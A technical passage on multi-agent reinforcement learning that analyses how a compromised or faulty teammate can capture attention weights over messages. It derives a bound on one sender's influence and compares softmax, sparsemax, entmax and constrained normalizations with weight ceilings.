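# Limiting the attention weight of each teammate's messages in multi-agent systems

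## How a receiver combines its teammates' messages

A multi-agent system is a group of agents, such as drones, cars, warehouse robots or players in a simulated game, that act in the same environment. Cooperating agents work towards a common goal and usually earn a common reward. Each agent picks its actions with a policy, which is a function from what the agent has observed to an action. Today this function is almost always a neural network. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the agents learn their policies by trial and error, as training adjusts the networks to increase the team's total reward.

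Agents of this kind rarely observe the whole environment. A drone senses only what is within its range, and a car near a junction may see only the few squares around it. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, describe the usual remedy, in which every agent encodes its local observations as a vector of numbers at each step and broadcasts it. Its teammates' policies take in that vector along with their own observations. Training determines what the numbers mean, because the same reward that shapes the agents' actions also shapes the networks that produce the messages.

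Fan, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative UAV Deployment*, trained five simulated drones to provide radio coverage for ten moving ground nodes. Each drone sensed only nearby nodes and could exchange messages only over links with a strong enough signal. The team covered an average of 76% of the nodes with messages and 65% without them. Without messages, the drones also crowded over the same nodes more often.

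An agent that receives messages from several teammates must combine them into one input of fixed size. The simplest way is to average them, which gives a message about an imminent collision the same weight as one about an empty road. Attention uses a weighted average instead, and recomputes the weights from the messages at every step. According to the survey *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the purpose is to favour the most informative peers.

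### From query to action

The classic example is *TarMAC*, short for Targeted Multi-Agent Communication (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2018), which the review *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) still uses to illustrate communication aimed at particular teammates. Each message goes from the agent that sends it (the sender) to an agent that combines its incoming messages (the receiver). The message has two parts: a signature, now more often called a key, which describes the kind of receiver the message is for, and a value vector, which holds the content. In most of the paper's experiments, the key had 16 numbers and the value vector had 32.

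The receiver computes a query, a vector of the same length as the key, from its hidden state, which is its running memory of past observations and messages. To get the score $s_j$ of sender $j$, it takes the dot product of the query with that sender's key (the two vectors multiplied entry by entry and summed) and divides by the square root of the key's length, here 4. The score is high when the key points the same way as the query, and for a given direction it grows in proportion to the size of the key's entries.

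Scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, so a further step has to turn them into shares of a whole. That step is the normalization, and the usual choice is softmax:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of senders and $a_j$ is the weight, or share, of sender $j$. The weights are never negative and sum to one. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the weights. Because of the exponential, adding one point to a sender's score multiplies its weight relative to any other sender's by about 2.7.

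Last, the receiver multiplies each value vector $v_j$ by its weight $a_j$ and adds up the results to get the aggregate, $a_1v_1 + \dots + a_nv_n$. In TarMAC, the receiver updates its hidden state using the aggregate and its latest observation. From that state, the policy computes the agent's next message and a probability for each action. The policy therefore receives its teammates' messages only as a weighted sum.

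In one experiment by Das and colleagues, four agents move over a picture of coloured shapes, each seeing a patch of five by five squares. Agents 1 and 2 must find red, agent 3 green and agent 4 blue. When agent 2 happens to pass over blue, agent 4 immediately starts putting its attention weight on agent 2's messages and ends up at the blue shape. Probably, agent 2's key encoded the colour it was on, agent 4's query encoded the colour it had to find, and agent 2's value vector carried the location.

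How much attention improves on plain averaging depends on the task. In that four-goal search, the success rate was 69.1% without communication, 82.4% with averaged messages and 85.8% with attention, and the gap between the last two was not much larger than the error bars. When all four agents were looking for red on a picture of the same size, averaging and attention tied at 89.5%, as one would expect, since a sighting of red is then equally useful to everyone. Attention had a clearer advantage at four connected road junctions with up to 20 cars, where a system that averages messages succeeded 78.9% of the time and TarMAC 84.6%. A second round of messages before each action raised TarMAC's success rate to 97.1%.

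The steps have changed little in eight years. In the drone system of Fan and colleagues, each drone broadcasts one vector of 64 numbers, and the receiver multiplies it by two learned matrices to get the key and the value vector. The query, scaled dot product, softmax and weighted sum then follow as in TarMAC, and a small network merges the result with the drone's own state before the policy chooses the direction of acceleration. Their comparison removed communication altogether and did not test averaged messages, so the 11 points of coverage measure the benefit of communication as a whole and give little information about attention in particular. Pina and colleagues use the same softmax and weighted sum. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (Shaik, Wang and Smereka, 2026) computes the score with a small learned network instead of the dot product, but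 still normalizes it with softmax.

Some recent designs rely entirely on this step. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), attention over a chosen set of teammates is the only channel between agents, so if the weights are wrong, a teammate's information has no other way to reach the receiver.

### A team of eight

Suppose a receiver has eight senders. (This example omits the receiver's own message, which TarMAC and the drone system also include in the average.) If all eight scores are equal, each sender has a weight of 1/8, or 0.125. If seven scores are equal and the eighth is higher by $d$, the eighth sender's weight is $e^d/(e^d+7)$.

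| Lead in score | Weight of the leading sender | Weight of each of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | 0.514 | 0.069 |
| 3 | 0.742 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.886 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 0.983 | 0.002 |

A lead of 2 gives one sender more than half of the average, and a lead of 4 gives it about 0.89. Ordinary keys and queries can produce leads this large. With TarMAC's keys of 16 numbers, suppose every entry of the query is either 1 or −1. A key that matches the query in every entry has a dot product of 16, and so a score of 4. A key that matches in half of the entries and has the opposite sign in the rest scores 0. If the matching sender doubles every number in its key, its score rises to 8 and its weight to 0.998.

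Suppose the receiver is searching for a target that lies either to the east or to the west, and each value vector is a single number: 1 for east, −1 for west, and 0 for a teammate that has found nothing. Seven senders have found nothing, and the eighth has seen the target in the east. The eighth is a decisive sender, meaning an honest teammate who alone has the information needed for the right action. With equal weights the aggregate is only 0.125, and whether that turns the receiver east depends on how strongly the policy responds to small changes. With a lead of 4, attention works as intended and the aggregate is 0.89, close to the 1 that the receiver would get if the decisive sender were its only teammate.

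Suppose instead that the eighth sender has seen nothing and an attacker controls it. It sends the same key and the value −1. Its weight is again 0.89 because the formula doesn't account for honesty, so the aggregate is −0.89 and the receiver heads west. A compromised sender can also take weight away from a decisive one. If the honest teammate's attention score is 4 above those of the six uninformed teammates and the compromised sender's is 8 above them, the compromised sender gets 0.98 of the weight and the honest one drops from 0.89 to 0.018.

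The design deliberately lets a sender influence how much weight its message gets. Das and colleagues stress that this weight depends on the sender's signature as well as on the receiver, which lets a teammate with urgent news reach the agents that need it. The drone system differs only in that the receiver computes the key, using a vector that the sender chose. In both systems, whoever controls a message can affect both its content and its weight.

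### One message that may be anything

All senders are honest during training, and the trained policy still treats them as honest in deployment. It may therefore keep routing information through agents that have become faulty or adversarial, which *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) calls a trust problem.

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) defines the threat as an attacker who, at every step, may replace fewer than half of the messages sent to a receiver with anything. The receiver does not know which messages were replaced, and the attacker may or may not know the receiver's policy. This definition also covers a broken sensor or a failing radio, since an accident can do no worse than the worst deliberate choice. In the basic case for the team of eight, seven messages are honest, one sender's message may be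 any vector, and the receiver can still rely on its own observations.

Encryption protects a message in transit, but an attacker who has broken into a teammate can alter the message before it is sent, as Sun and colleagues note. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) add in *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* that such forgeries carry the teammate's legitimate identity, and that learned messages are opaque vectors, so the receiver has little basis for telling false messages from true ones.

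The other feature is that the receiver's own knowledge is least helpful for judging the most important messages. In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built a receiver that estimates each message's reliability from its own observations and memory. For example, it can rate a message as less reliable if the message places the target somewhere the receiver has already searched. But they report that the method loses robustness when messages are likely to carry unique information. Messages from a decisive sender fit this description, and so do effective false messages.

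Corrupting the messages to one receiver at a time can seriously harm a team. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) attacked a simulated road network with up to 20 cars and four junctions. They altered messages to a single car at a time, in about a quarter of the time steps, with full knowledge of the policies. Average collisions per episode rose from 0.14 to between 12 and 14 under their two strongest attacks. These cars shared their raw observations and used no attention, so the result concerns the danger of trusting messages in general. The harm was much smaller when the cars used a learned code of a few discrete symbols, with no attack in the study raising the average above 0.67.

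The clearest demonstration that one entry can capture the weights comes from image recognition, where attention applies the same arithmetic to patches of a picture. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) placed a small adversarial patch in an image and shifted its key towards the cluster of queries. The patch drew the attention of all the queries, and the model no longer detected the remaining objects. The attacker's task is, if anything, simpler in a team, because a receiver often has only one query while an image model has many.

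Teams also concentrate their communication without any attacker. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted how often pairs of agents talked under T2MAC, a method that learns which agents should communicate. About 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the messages. These figures measure messages rather than attention weights, but they suggest that a trained team may already depend on a few senders. An attacker who takes over one of those senders gains its influence over the team.

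Fixing every sender's weight at 0.125 would prevent any one sender from capturing the average, but it would also remove most of the benefit of attention. The problem is how far a receiver can limit any one sender's share while still letting the team follow a decisive sender. A receiver can put a hard ceiling on the weight, replace softmax with a sparse normalization, or apply a temperature or a bound to the scores. Other designs limit a message's content as well as its weight, or adjust a sender's ceiling according to its record.

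## What a limit on weight does to one sender's influence

Under a ceiling of 0.3, no sender can receive more than 30% of the weight in the receiver's average. A sender's influence is the largest change it can cause in that average, or in the receiver's action, by changing its message. Influence depends on the sender's weight, the length of the value vectors, and how strongly the policy responds to the average, so a designer can't determine it from the ceiling alone.

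### Weight and influence

The best evidence that weight is a poor guide to effect comes from language models, where attention averages over tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of messages. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) express a token's contribution to the output as the product of three factors: its weight, the length of its value vector relative to the output, and how closely that vector's direction matches the output's. They ranked tokens by four measures of importance, removed tokens from four language models according to each ranking, and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Raw attention weight was the least reliable measure, and the product of all three factors was the most reliable. The first token of a text often had a large weight but contributed very little. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) had reported something similar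 for the language model BERT, which gave high weight to separator marks with short vectors.

These measures describe only the message a sender sent, whereas influence covers every message it could send. A sender with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0 contributes nothing to the aggregate, but changing its value to −1 would move the aggregate by 0.9.

Removal tests can mislead in the same way. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, give the exact shift when a language model drops one token to save memory. In this report's notation, with $z$ for the aggregate, dropping sender $j$ and rescaling the other weights moves the aggregate by

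$$\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,(z - v_j)$$

If all eight teammates report 1, the aggregate $z$ equals each $v_j$, so dropping any one teammate leaves $z$ unchanged, even if that teammate has a weight of 0.9. If the teammate with a weight of 0.9 reports −1 instead and the others still report 1, $z$ falls from 1 to −0.8.

### Deriving the bound

A bound on influence therefore has to cover any replacement message. It follows from three premises:

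- raising one sender's score lowers every other sender's weight, or at least raises none of them;
- no weight exceeds the ceiling $u$;
- no value vector is longer than $V$.

Suppose sender $k$ replaces its message while all the others keep theirs. Write $a_j$ for the weights before the change and $b_j$ for the weights after it, and suppose that sender $k$'s weight rises from $a_k$ to $b_k$. (If it falls, swap "before" and "after", since the distance between the two aggregates is the same in both directions.)

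The weights still sum to one, so the other senders together lose exactly $b_k - a_k$, and none of them gains. Two things have left the average: the sender's old vector $v_k$, which had weight $a_k$, and slices of the other senders' vectors, with a total weight of $b_k - a_k$. Together they had weight $b_k$. The sender's new vector $v_k'$ takes their place with the same weight:

$$z' - z = b_k v_k' - \Big(a_k v_k + \sum_{j \ne k} (a_j - b_j)\, v_j\Big)$$

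The length of $b_k v_k'$ is at most $b_k V$. In the bracket, the coefficients are non-negative and sum to $b_k$, and no vector is longer than $V$, so the bracket's length is also at most $b_k V$. The difference of two vectors is never longer than their lengths added together, so

$$\|z' - z\| \le 2 b_k V \le 2uV$$

With $u = 0.3$ and $V = 1$, one sender can move the aggregate by at most 0.6. Without a ceiling, $u$ is 1 and one sender can move the aggregate by up to 2, the full distance between the two most extreme aggregates.

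The bound already accounts for the weight a sender takes from its teammates. The sender's own term can change by up to $2uV$, from $uV$ in one direction to $uV$ in the other, and the weight it takes can contribute up to $uV$ more, but these two effects can't both be at their largest. If the sender's own term changes by the full $2uV$, the sender already had weight $u$ and can't take any more. If it takes $u$ from its teammates, it started with no weight, so its own term grows only from zero to $uV$.

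Suppose all eight senders report 1, and one of them switches to −1 and raises its weight to the ceiling of 0.3:

| Its weight before | Change in its own term | Change in the other seven terms | Change in the aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.300 | −0.300 | −0.6 |
| 0.125 | −0.425 | −0.175 | −0.6 |
| 0.3 | −0.600 | 0 | −0.6 |

The aggregate falls from 1 to 0.4 in every row, so the premises allow no smaller bound than $2uV$.

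*ForesightKV* (2026) proves a similar result for language models. If no value vector is longer than $C$, then dropping tokens with a combined weight of $\varepsilon$ moves the output by at most $2C\varepsilon$, including the effect of rescaling the remaining weights. Applying that result twice, once to remove the old message and once to add the new one, would give a bound of $4uV$ on the effect of replacing a message. Tracking the weight directly gives $2uV$, which is half as large.

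The derivation makes no assumptions about keys or scores, so the bound holds even if a compromised sender makes its key as large as it likes, or if a tiny change in the key takes its weight from almost zero to the ceiling. Most theory on the sensitivity of attention is about how fast the output changes when the inputs change slightly. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that for ordinary dot-product attention this rate has no finite bound unless the inputs are limited. Even for limited inputs, the known bounds grow with the size and number of the inputs, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). An attacker who can replace a whole message has no reason to keep the change small, so a bound that holds for changes of any size is more useful here.

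### When a premise fails

Softmax satisfies the premise about the other senders' weights, because raising one score only enlarges the denominator of every other weight. The premise can fail in designs where one message affects another's score, such as Hu and colleagues' Herald system, in which the receiver judges each message partly by its consistency with the others.

The ceiling may then protect very little. Suppose four honest senders report 1, three report −1, and the first four hold a weight of 0.25 each, so the aggregate is 1. If an eighth sender reported −1 and its message shifted the weights to 0.3 for each of the three dissenters and 0.1 for itself, the aggregate would become −1. It would move by the full 2, although no weight exceeded 0.3 and the eighth sender held only 0.1.

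The limit on the length of value vectors is even more important than the limit on weight. If a sender can choose a vector of any length, a vector of length 1,000 at a weight of 0.3 moves the aggregate by about 300. At a weight of 0.01, a vector of length 30,000 has the same effect. A ceiling on weight alone therefore doesn't bound the sender's influence. Limiting length to $V$ bounds it at $2V$ even without a ceiling on weight, and adding a ceiling of $u$ reduces the bound to $2uV$.

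An attacker would probably find the route through content early. Lovisotto and colleagues found that when a patch changes slightly, the effect on an image model's output through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the effect through the value vectors. Standard attacks follow the stronger effect, so they mostly change content and barely change the weights. Testing with only these attacks gives little evidence of whether a ceiling works, because they rarely push a weight up to it.

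A limit on vector length may have little effect on honest senders. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* reports that in BERT, the vectors that attention averages were typically between 0.78 and 1.22 times their mean length. If the vectors from a trained team's messages vary as little in length, the receiver could set the limit $V$ just above the usual range and shorten any vector that exceeds it.

### The same problem in robust statistics

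A single bad observation can ruin an average. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) traces robust statistics, the field that studies this problem, to work by Huber and Hampel in the 1960s and describes its two classical measures. The influence function is the shift in a statistic caused by contamination at a point $x$, divided by the share of contaminated data, as that share shrinks to zero. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the data that someone must corrupt to push the statistic arbitrarily far.

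Replacing a share $\varepsilon$ of the data with the value $x$ shifts the mean by $\varepsilon(x - \text{mean})$, so the influence function is $x - \text{mean}$, which grows without limit as $x$ does. The shift has the same form in attention. If the other senders' messages average to $h$, a sender with weight $a$ and vector $v$ shifts the aggregate away from $h$ by $a(v - h)$. A ceiling on weight limits $a$ but not $v - h$, which only a limit on the vector's length can restrict.

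The breakdown point leads to the same conclusion. As *A method for sparse and robust independent component analysis* (2025) explains, one corrupted observation can break the mean, while breaking the median takes half of the sample. One sender can still break an attention average that limits weight but not length. With a length limit $V$, the aggregate can't be longer than $V$ even if every sender is corrupt, so the breakdown point is no longer useful to a designer. The useful measure is then how far one sender can move the aggregate within that range, which is at most $2uV$.

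A receiver could take a weighted median instead. *Robust Scale Estimation in Additive Noise via Weighted Order Statistics* (2026) notes that a weighted median stays bounded as long as corrupted entries hold less than half of the total weight. Any ceiling below 0.5 would then stop a single sender from pushing the result arbitrarily far, even without a limit on length. The weighted median has a serious drawback for a team that relies on a decisive sender. If one teammate with a weight of 0.3 reports a sighting as 1 and the other seven report 0, the weighted median is 0, so the receiver misses the sighting.

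A single report can also move a median a long way. If two teammates report 0 and two report 100, a fifth can set the median to either value. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) therefore sets a stricter standard for voting systems: deleting any one voter's input must change the result by less than an amount fixed in advance, whatever the others submit. The paper proves that neither the mean nor the median meets this standard.

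One of their replacements builds on a clipped mean, which moves every vote into an interval around a central value and then averages them. If the centre is fixed, one of $n$ voters can change the clipped mean by at most $2/n$ times the interval's radius. This is $2uV$ for equal weights $u = 1/n$ and $V$ equal to the radius.

### From the aggregate to the action

A shift of 0.6 in the aggregate may be harmless for one policy and disastrous for another. Suppose the policy assigns each action a number, called its preference, and the receiver takes the action with the highest preference. The gap is the difference between the two highest preferences. The effect of a shift depends on how fast the gap can change as the aggregate shifts, and the usual measure of this is the Lipschitz constant. Kim and colleagues define it as the smallest number $K$ such that changing a function's input by some amount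 never changes its output by more than $K$ times that amount.

Let $L$ be a number such that the difference between any two preferences changes at most $L$ times as fast as the aggregate. This is the policy's gain. One sender can move the aggregate by at most $2uV$, so it can change the difference by at most $2uVL$. The action can't change if

$$2uVL < \text{gap}$$

With $V = 1$, $L = 2$ and a gap of 1, this requires $4u < 1$, so $u$ must be below 0.25. A ceiling of 0.3 is too high, because one sender could then change the difference by up to 1.2.

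Lowering the ceiling can compensate for only a limited amount of gain. Eight weights that sum to one can't all be below 0.125, so with a gap of 1 the condition can't be met once $L$ is 4 or more. A receiver could use a lower ceiling only if it had a null option, an extra entry that takes the weight the ceiling keeps from the senders.

*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2023) uses a condition of this kind for single agents whose observations an attacker may alter. In its policy network, no preference can change by more than the largest change in any one input number. The chosen action is then safe as long as that change is smaller than half the gap. The limit is half the gap because the top preference may fall while the runner-up rises, which can shrink the gap by twice the input change, so $L = 2$ in the notation used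 here. The $2uV$ bound also holds for this way of measuring a change, provided that $V$ is measured the same way. With $V = 1$ and a gap of 1, the network would therefore need the ceiling of 0.25 from the example.

The receiver can check the condition while it is acting, even though it sees only messages that may already be false. The honest aggregate lies within $2uV$ of the received one. If the gap at the received aggregate is larger than $2uVL$, the honest message would have led to the same action. Passing the check means only that no single sender decided the action, which may still be wrong. The check can fail without any interference, because any sender whose message changes the receiver's action will make it fail, as it should.

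Continuous actions, such as a drone's acceleration, have no gap to protect. The limit instead keeps one sender from changing the action by more than $2uV$ times the policy's Lipschitz constant. In both cases the guarantee covers only a single decision, so small shifts may still accumulate over many rounds.

Sun and colleagues get a guarantee about actions without limiting weights or gain. They have the policy choose an action from each of many small random subsets of the messages, then take the majority's choice. If the majority is large enough, some set of honest messages supports that action, however steep the policy is. But this method can also outvote a decisive sender, because each sender appears in only some of the subsets (three of every eight, with eight senders and subsets of three).

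### Retraining can raise the gain

The main objection to weight ceilings is that training can work around them. In the earlier search for a target, a decisive sender reports 1 for east and the rest report 0. Suppose the receiver's own observations favour west, so that its preference for west over east is $1 - Lz$. Ordinary attention gave an aggregate of $z = 0.89$, so at $L = 2$ the preference is $1 - 1.78 = -0.78$, and the receiver correctly turns east.

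A ceiling of 0.3 changes the result to $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, so the receiver keeps going west and misses the target. If the team then trains under the ceiling, it earns more reward whenever the receiver responds to such reports, and the simplest way to produce that behavior is a steeper response. At $L = 6$ the preference is $1 - 1.8 = -0.8$, almost exactly what it was before the ceiling, and a compromised sender who falsely reports 1 can turn the receiver east again. One sender could change the preference by at most 4 without the ceiling, 1.2 with the ceiling before retraining, and 3.6 after retraining.

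The objection holds for reports that only one teammate makes, but not for information that the whole team shares. Suppose all eight senders honestly report 1, and then one switches to −1, which lowers the aggregate to 0.4. At $L = 2$ the preference for west goes from −1 to 0.2, so the attack succeeds. At $L = 6$ it goes from −5 to −1.4, and the receiver still turns east. The steeper policy is safer here because its gap has grown proportionally more than its gain. Multiplying every preference by ten would not change either outcome. Retraining can reduce the ratio of the gap to the gain in situations where one report has to override everything else the receiver knows.

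A team's performance does not show whether it has lost its protection in this way. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained two image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate on unaltered images. The upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was 15.2 for one and 7,618.8 for the other, and the network with the lower bound stayed more accurate as attacks grew stronger. Ordinary training can also raise sensitivity a great deal. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the matrix that turns inputs into attention scores in the first layer of one image model could stretch a vector by a factor of at most 0.80 before training and 60.96 after it. A ceiling would limit the weights that this matrix affects, but ordinary training does not restrain the layers after the aggregate either.

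Reward can be just as uninformative. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) altered the observations of three out of six agents in a simulated hand-manipulation task. For one training method, the safety cost rose from 0 to 21.4 while the reward rose slightly, from 618.7 to 626.6. They also prove that the largest possible rise in safety cost from one attacked step is proportional to the policies' gain, the size of the alteration and the square of the number of agents affected. If the aggregate counts as part of an observation, $2uV$ replaces the size of the alteration. One compromised sender broadcasting to eight receivers affects eight agents, so the bound is 64 times the bound for one affected agent.

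A designer can limit gain during training. The Lipschitz constant of a simple network is at most the product of its layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) applies this bound by checking every matrix after each training update and scaling it down if its norm exceeds a chosen limit. If the product for the whole policy is $K$, the difference between two preferences changes at most $\sqrt{2}K$ times as fast as the aggregate. Three layers with norms of at most 1.12 would keep $L$ below 2.

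Such limits can hurt performance. Newhouse and colleagues trained a 145-million-parameter language model with a Lipschitz bound of 10, and it predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unrestricted model. Smoothing a policy can lower its gain, but according to *CROP* (2021), too much smoothing also narrows the gap between the values of the two best actions so much that the guaranteed safety margin shrinks. Nie and colleagues avoid some of this by fixing the gain in the network's design and then training the network to widen the gap.

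The alternative is to leave training alone and measure the gain afterwards. Multiplying layer norms is easy but can greatly overestimate the gain. When Newhouse and colleagues relaxed their limits until the language model matched the unrestricted one, the product reached $10^{264}$, although the model's internal values stayed small. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) bounded the gain of a home heating and cooling policy with LipSDP, an optimization method that gives a tighter bound by accounting for how the layers interact.

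Even a tight bound on the Lipschitz constant reflects the policy's steepest point anywhere, and *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) points out that a policy with a large constant isn't necessarily fragile. The safety condition needs $L$ to hold only for aggregates within $2uV$ of the current one. A lower ceiling on weight therefore reduces how far a sender can move the aggregate and shrinks the region in which the policy has to be smooth.

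## Sparse weights and hard ceilings

The $2uV$ bound on one sender's influence assumes a normalization that never gives any sender a weight above $u$. Softmax sets no such limit. A sparse normalization, which gives some senders a weight of exactly zero, lets one sender take all of the weight with a much smaller lead over the others than under softmax. To limit the largest weight, a designer has to build the ceiling into the normalization.

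### Sparsemax

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed sparsemax as a replacement for softmax. A receiver with three senders has three scores, which together mark a point in space. The valid weights, which are non-negative and sum to one, form a flat triangle in the same space, with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Sparsemax picks the point of the triangle nearest to the scores. With $n$ senders,

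$$\text{sparsemax}(s) = \arg\min_{a}\ (a_1 - s_1)^2 + \dots + (a_n - s_n)^2$$

where $a$ ranges over all valid weights. Mathematicians call this a projection. The nearest point often lies on an edge or at a corner, where some of the weights are zero.

The solution subtracts the same threshold $\tau$ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

$$a_j = \max(0,\ s_j - \tau)$$

The only work is to find the $\tau$ that makes the weights sum to one:

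1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, as $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge s_{(n)}$.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which $1 + k\,s_{(k)} > s_{(1)} + \dots + s_{(k)}$. This is the number of senders with a weight above zero.
3. Set $\tau = (s_{(1)} + \dots + s_{(k)} - 1)/k$.

Sorting takes time proportional to $n \log n$, and faster algorithms need time proportional only to $n$, the same as softmax.

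For three senders with scores of 1.2, 0.8 and −0.2, the softmax exponentials are 3.32, 2.23 and 0.82, which sum to 6.36, so the weights are 0.52, 0.35 and 0.13. For sparsemax, $k = 2$ passes the test because $1 + 2 \times 0.8 = 2.6$ is more than $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, but $k = 3$ fails because $1 + 3 \times (-0.2) = 0.4$ is less than 1.8. The threshold is therefore $(2 - 1)/2 = 0.5$, and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

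A sender whose score is below the threshold contributes nothing to the aggregate, however large its value vector is. Sparsity also stops uninformed teammates from diluting a decisive sender's report. In a team of eight, if that sender's score is 2 higher than everyone else's, softmax still gives the seven uninformed teammates 49% of the weight, while sparsemax gives them none.

This protects against a faulty sender whose messages happen to score low, but much less against an attacker, who can change the key until the score clears the threshold.

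### A small lead takes all the weight

Martins and Astudillo prove that an entry receives a weight of exactly 1 whenever its score is at least 1 above every other. If that entry's score is $s_1$, the threshold in the formula is $s_1 - 1$, which gives it a weight of 1. Every other entry gets a weight of 0 because its score is at or below the threshold.

In *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019) placed softmax and sparsemax in a single family called entmax. Each function in the family returns the weights that maximize the weighted average score, $a_1s_1 + \dots + a_ns_n$, plus a bonus for spreading the weight out. For softmax the bonus is Shannon entropy, which has infinite slope at zero weight, so every sender gets some weight. For sparsemax the bonus is half the sum of $a_j(1 - a_j)$, which has a finite slope there, so a sender with a low enough score gets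 zero weight.

A number $\alpha$ sets the position between the two:

$$a_j = \max\big(0,\ (\alpha - 1)s_j - \tau\big)^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

This is sparsemax at $\alpha = 2$ and approaches softmax as $\alpha$ falls towards 1. For most values of $\alpha$, bisection finds $\tau$ by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Peters and colleagues also give an exact method for $\alpha = 1.5$ that sorts the scores and solves a quadratic equation.

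Any $\alpha$ above 1 can produce weights of zero, and any $\alpha$ above 1 can also give one sender everything. The lead this takes is $1/(\alpha - 1)$, which is 1 for sparsemax, 2 at $\alpha = 1.5$ and 10 at $\alpha = 1.1$. In a team of eight where seven scores are equal, the leader's weight is:

| Lead in score | Softmax | Entmax, $\alpha = 1.5$ | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
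| 0.5 | 0.191 | 0.316 | 0.563 |
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.563 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.514 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.886 | 1 | 1 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to sparsemax, because a team that trains with it may learn to produce smaller score differences. But a compromised sender doesn't have to stay within the range of scores seen in training. If the design puts no limit on keys, the sender can easily get a lead of 1.

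A decisive sender fares worse under sparsemax than under softmax. When an honest teammate scored 4 above the uninformed ones and a compromised sender scored 8 above them, softmax gave the honest report a weight of 0.018. Sparsemax gives it a weight of zero, which excludes it from the aggregate, so no policy can respond to it.

Sparse attention does not seem to reduce accuracy much in language tasks. Martins and Astudillo found that sparsemax performed about as well as softmax at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Peters and colleagues trained models to inflect words, for example to turn "draw" into "drawn". With a softmax output layer and plenty of training data, accuracy was 93.2% with softmax attention, 92.3% with entmax at $\alpha = 1.5$ and 91.0% with sparsemax. When the output layer used entmax at $\alpha = 1.5$ instead, the three scores were 94.4%, 94.4% and 94.1%. These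 results show that networks can learn through sparse weights. They are weak evidence about a team in which one rare message decides the outcome, because losing that message would barely change average accuracy.

### Two normalizations with a ceiling

Cutting any softmax weight above $u$ down to $u$ and then rescaling all the weights to sum to one does not enforce a ceiling of $u$, because rescaling raises the weight that was just cut. With a ceiling of 0.5, weights of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) become (0.5, 0.05, 0.05), which sum to 0.6. Dividing by 0.6 raises the largest weight to 0.83. When only one weight $p$ exceeds $u$, it ends up at $u/(u + 1 - p)$, which approaches 1 as $p$ does, so the procedure sets no ceiling below 1.

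Constrained softmax fixes this by holding the leader at 0.5 and rescaling only the others, which gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Malaviya, Ferreira and Martins (2018), in *Sparse and Constrained Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, credit the method to Martins and Kreutzer (2017). They define its output as the valid weights $a_j$ closest to the softmax weights $p_j$, subject to $a_j \le u_j$ for every sender. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of $a_j \ln(a_j/p_j)$.

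One can derive the solution with Lagrange multipliers. At the minimum, every sender below its ceiling must have the same value of $\ln(a_j/p_j)$. Otherwise, moving a little weight from a sender with a high value to one with a low value would bring the weights closer to softmax. The senders below their ceilings therefore keep their softmax proportions, and all of them grow by the same factor $c$:

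$$a_j = \min(u_j,\ c\,p_j)$$

To compute it, we hold every sender that exceeds its ceiling at the ceiling and share the remaining weight among the others in proportion to $p_j$. If this pushes another sender over its ceiling, we hold that one too and repeat. A sender held at its ceiling stays there, because $c$ only grows. According to Malaviya and colleagues, the calculation takes time proportional to $n \log n$.

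For the scores of 1.2, 0.8 and −0.2, the softmax weights were 0.52, 0.35 and 0.13. With a ceiling of 0.5, the first sender's weight drops to 0.5 and the other two share the remaining 0.5 in the ratio 0.35 to 0.13, which gives weights of 0.5, 0.37 and 0.13.

Malaviya and colleagues added constrained sparsemax, which picks the valid weights nearest to the scores, as sparsemax does, but again requires $a_j \le u_j$. Its solution is

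$$a_j = \max\big(0,\ \min(u_j,\ s_j - \tau)\big)$$

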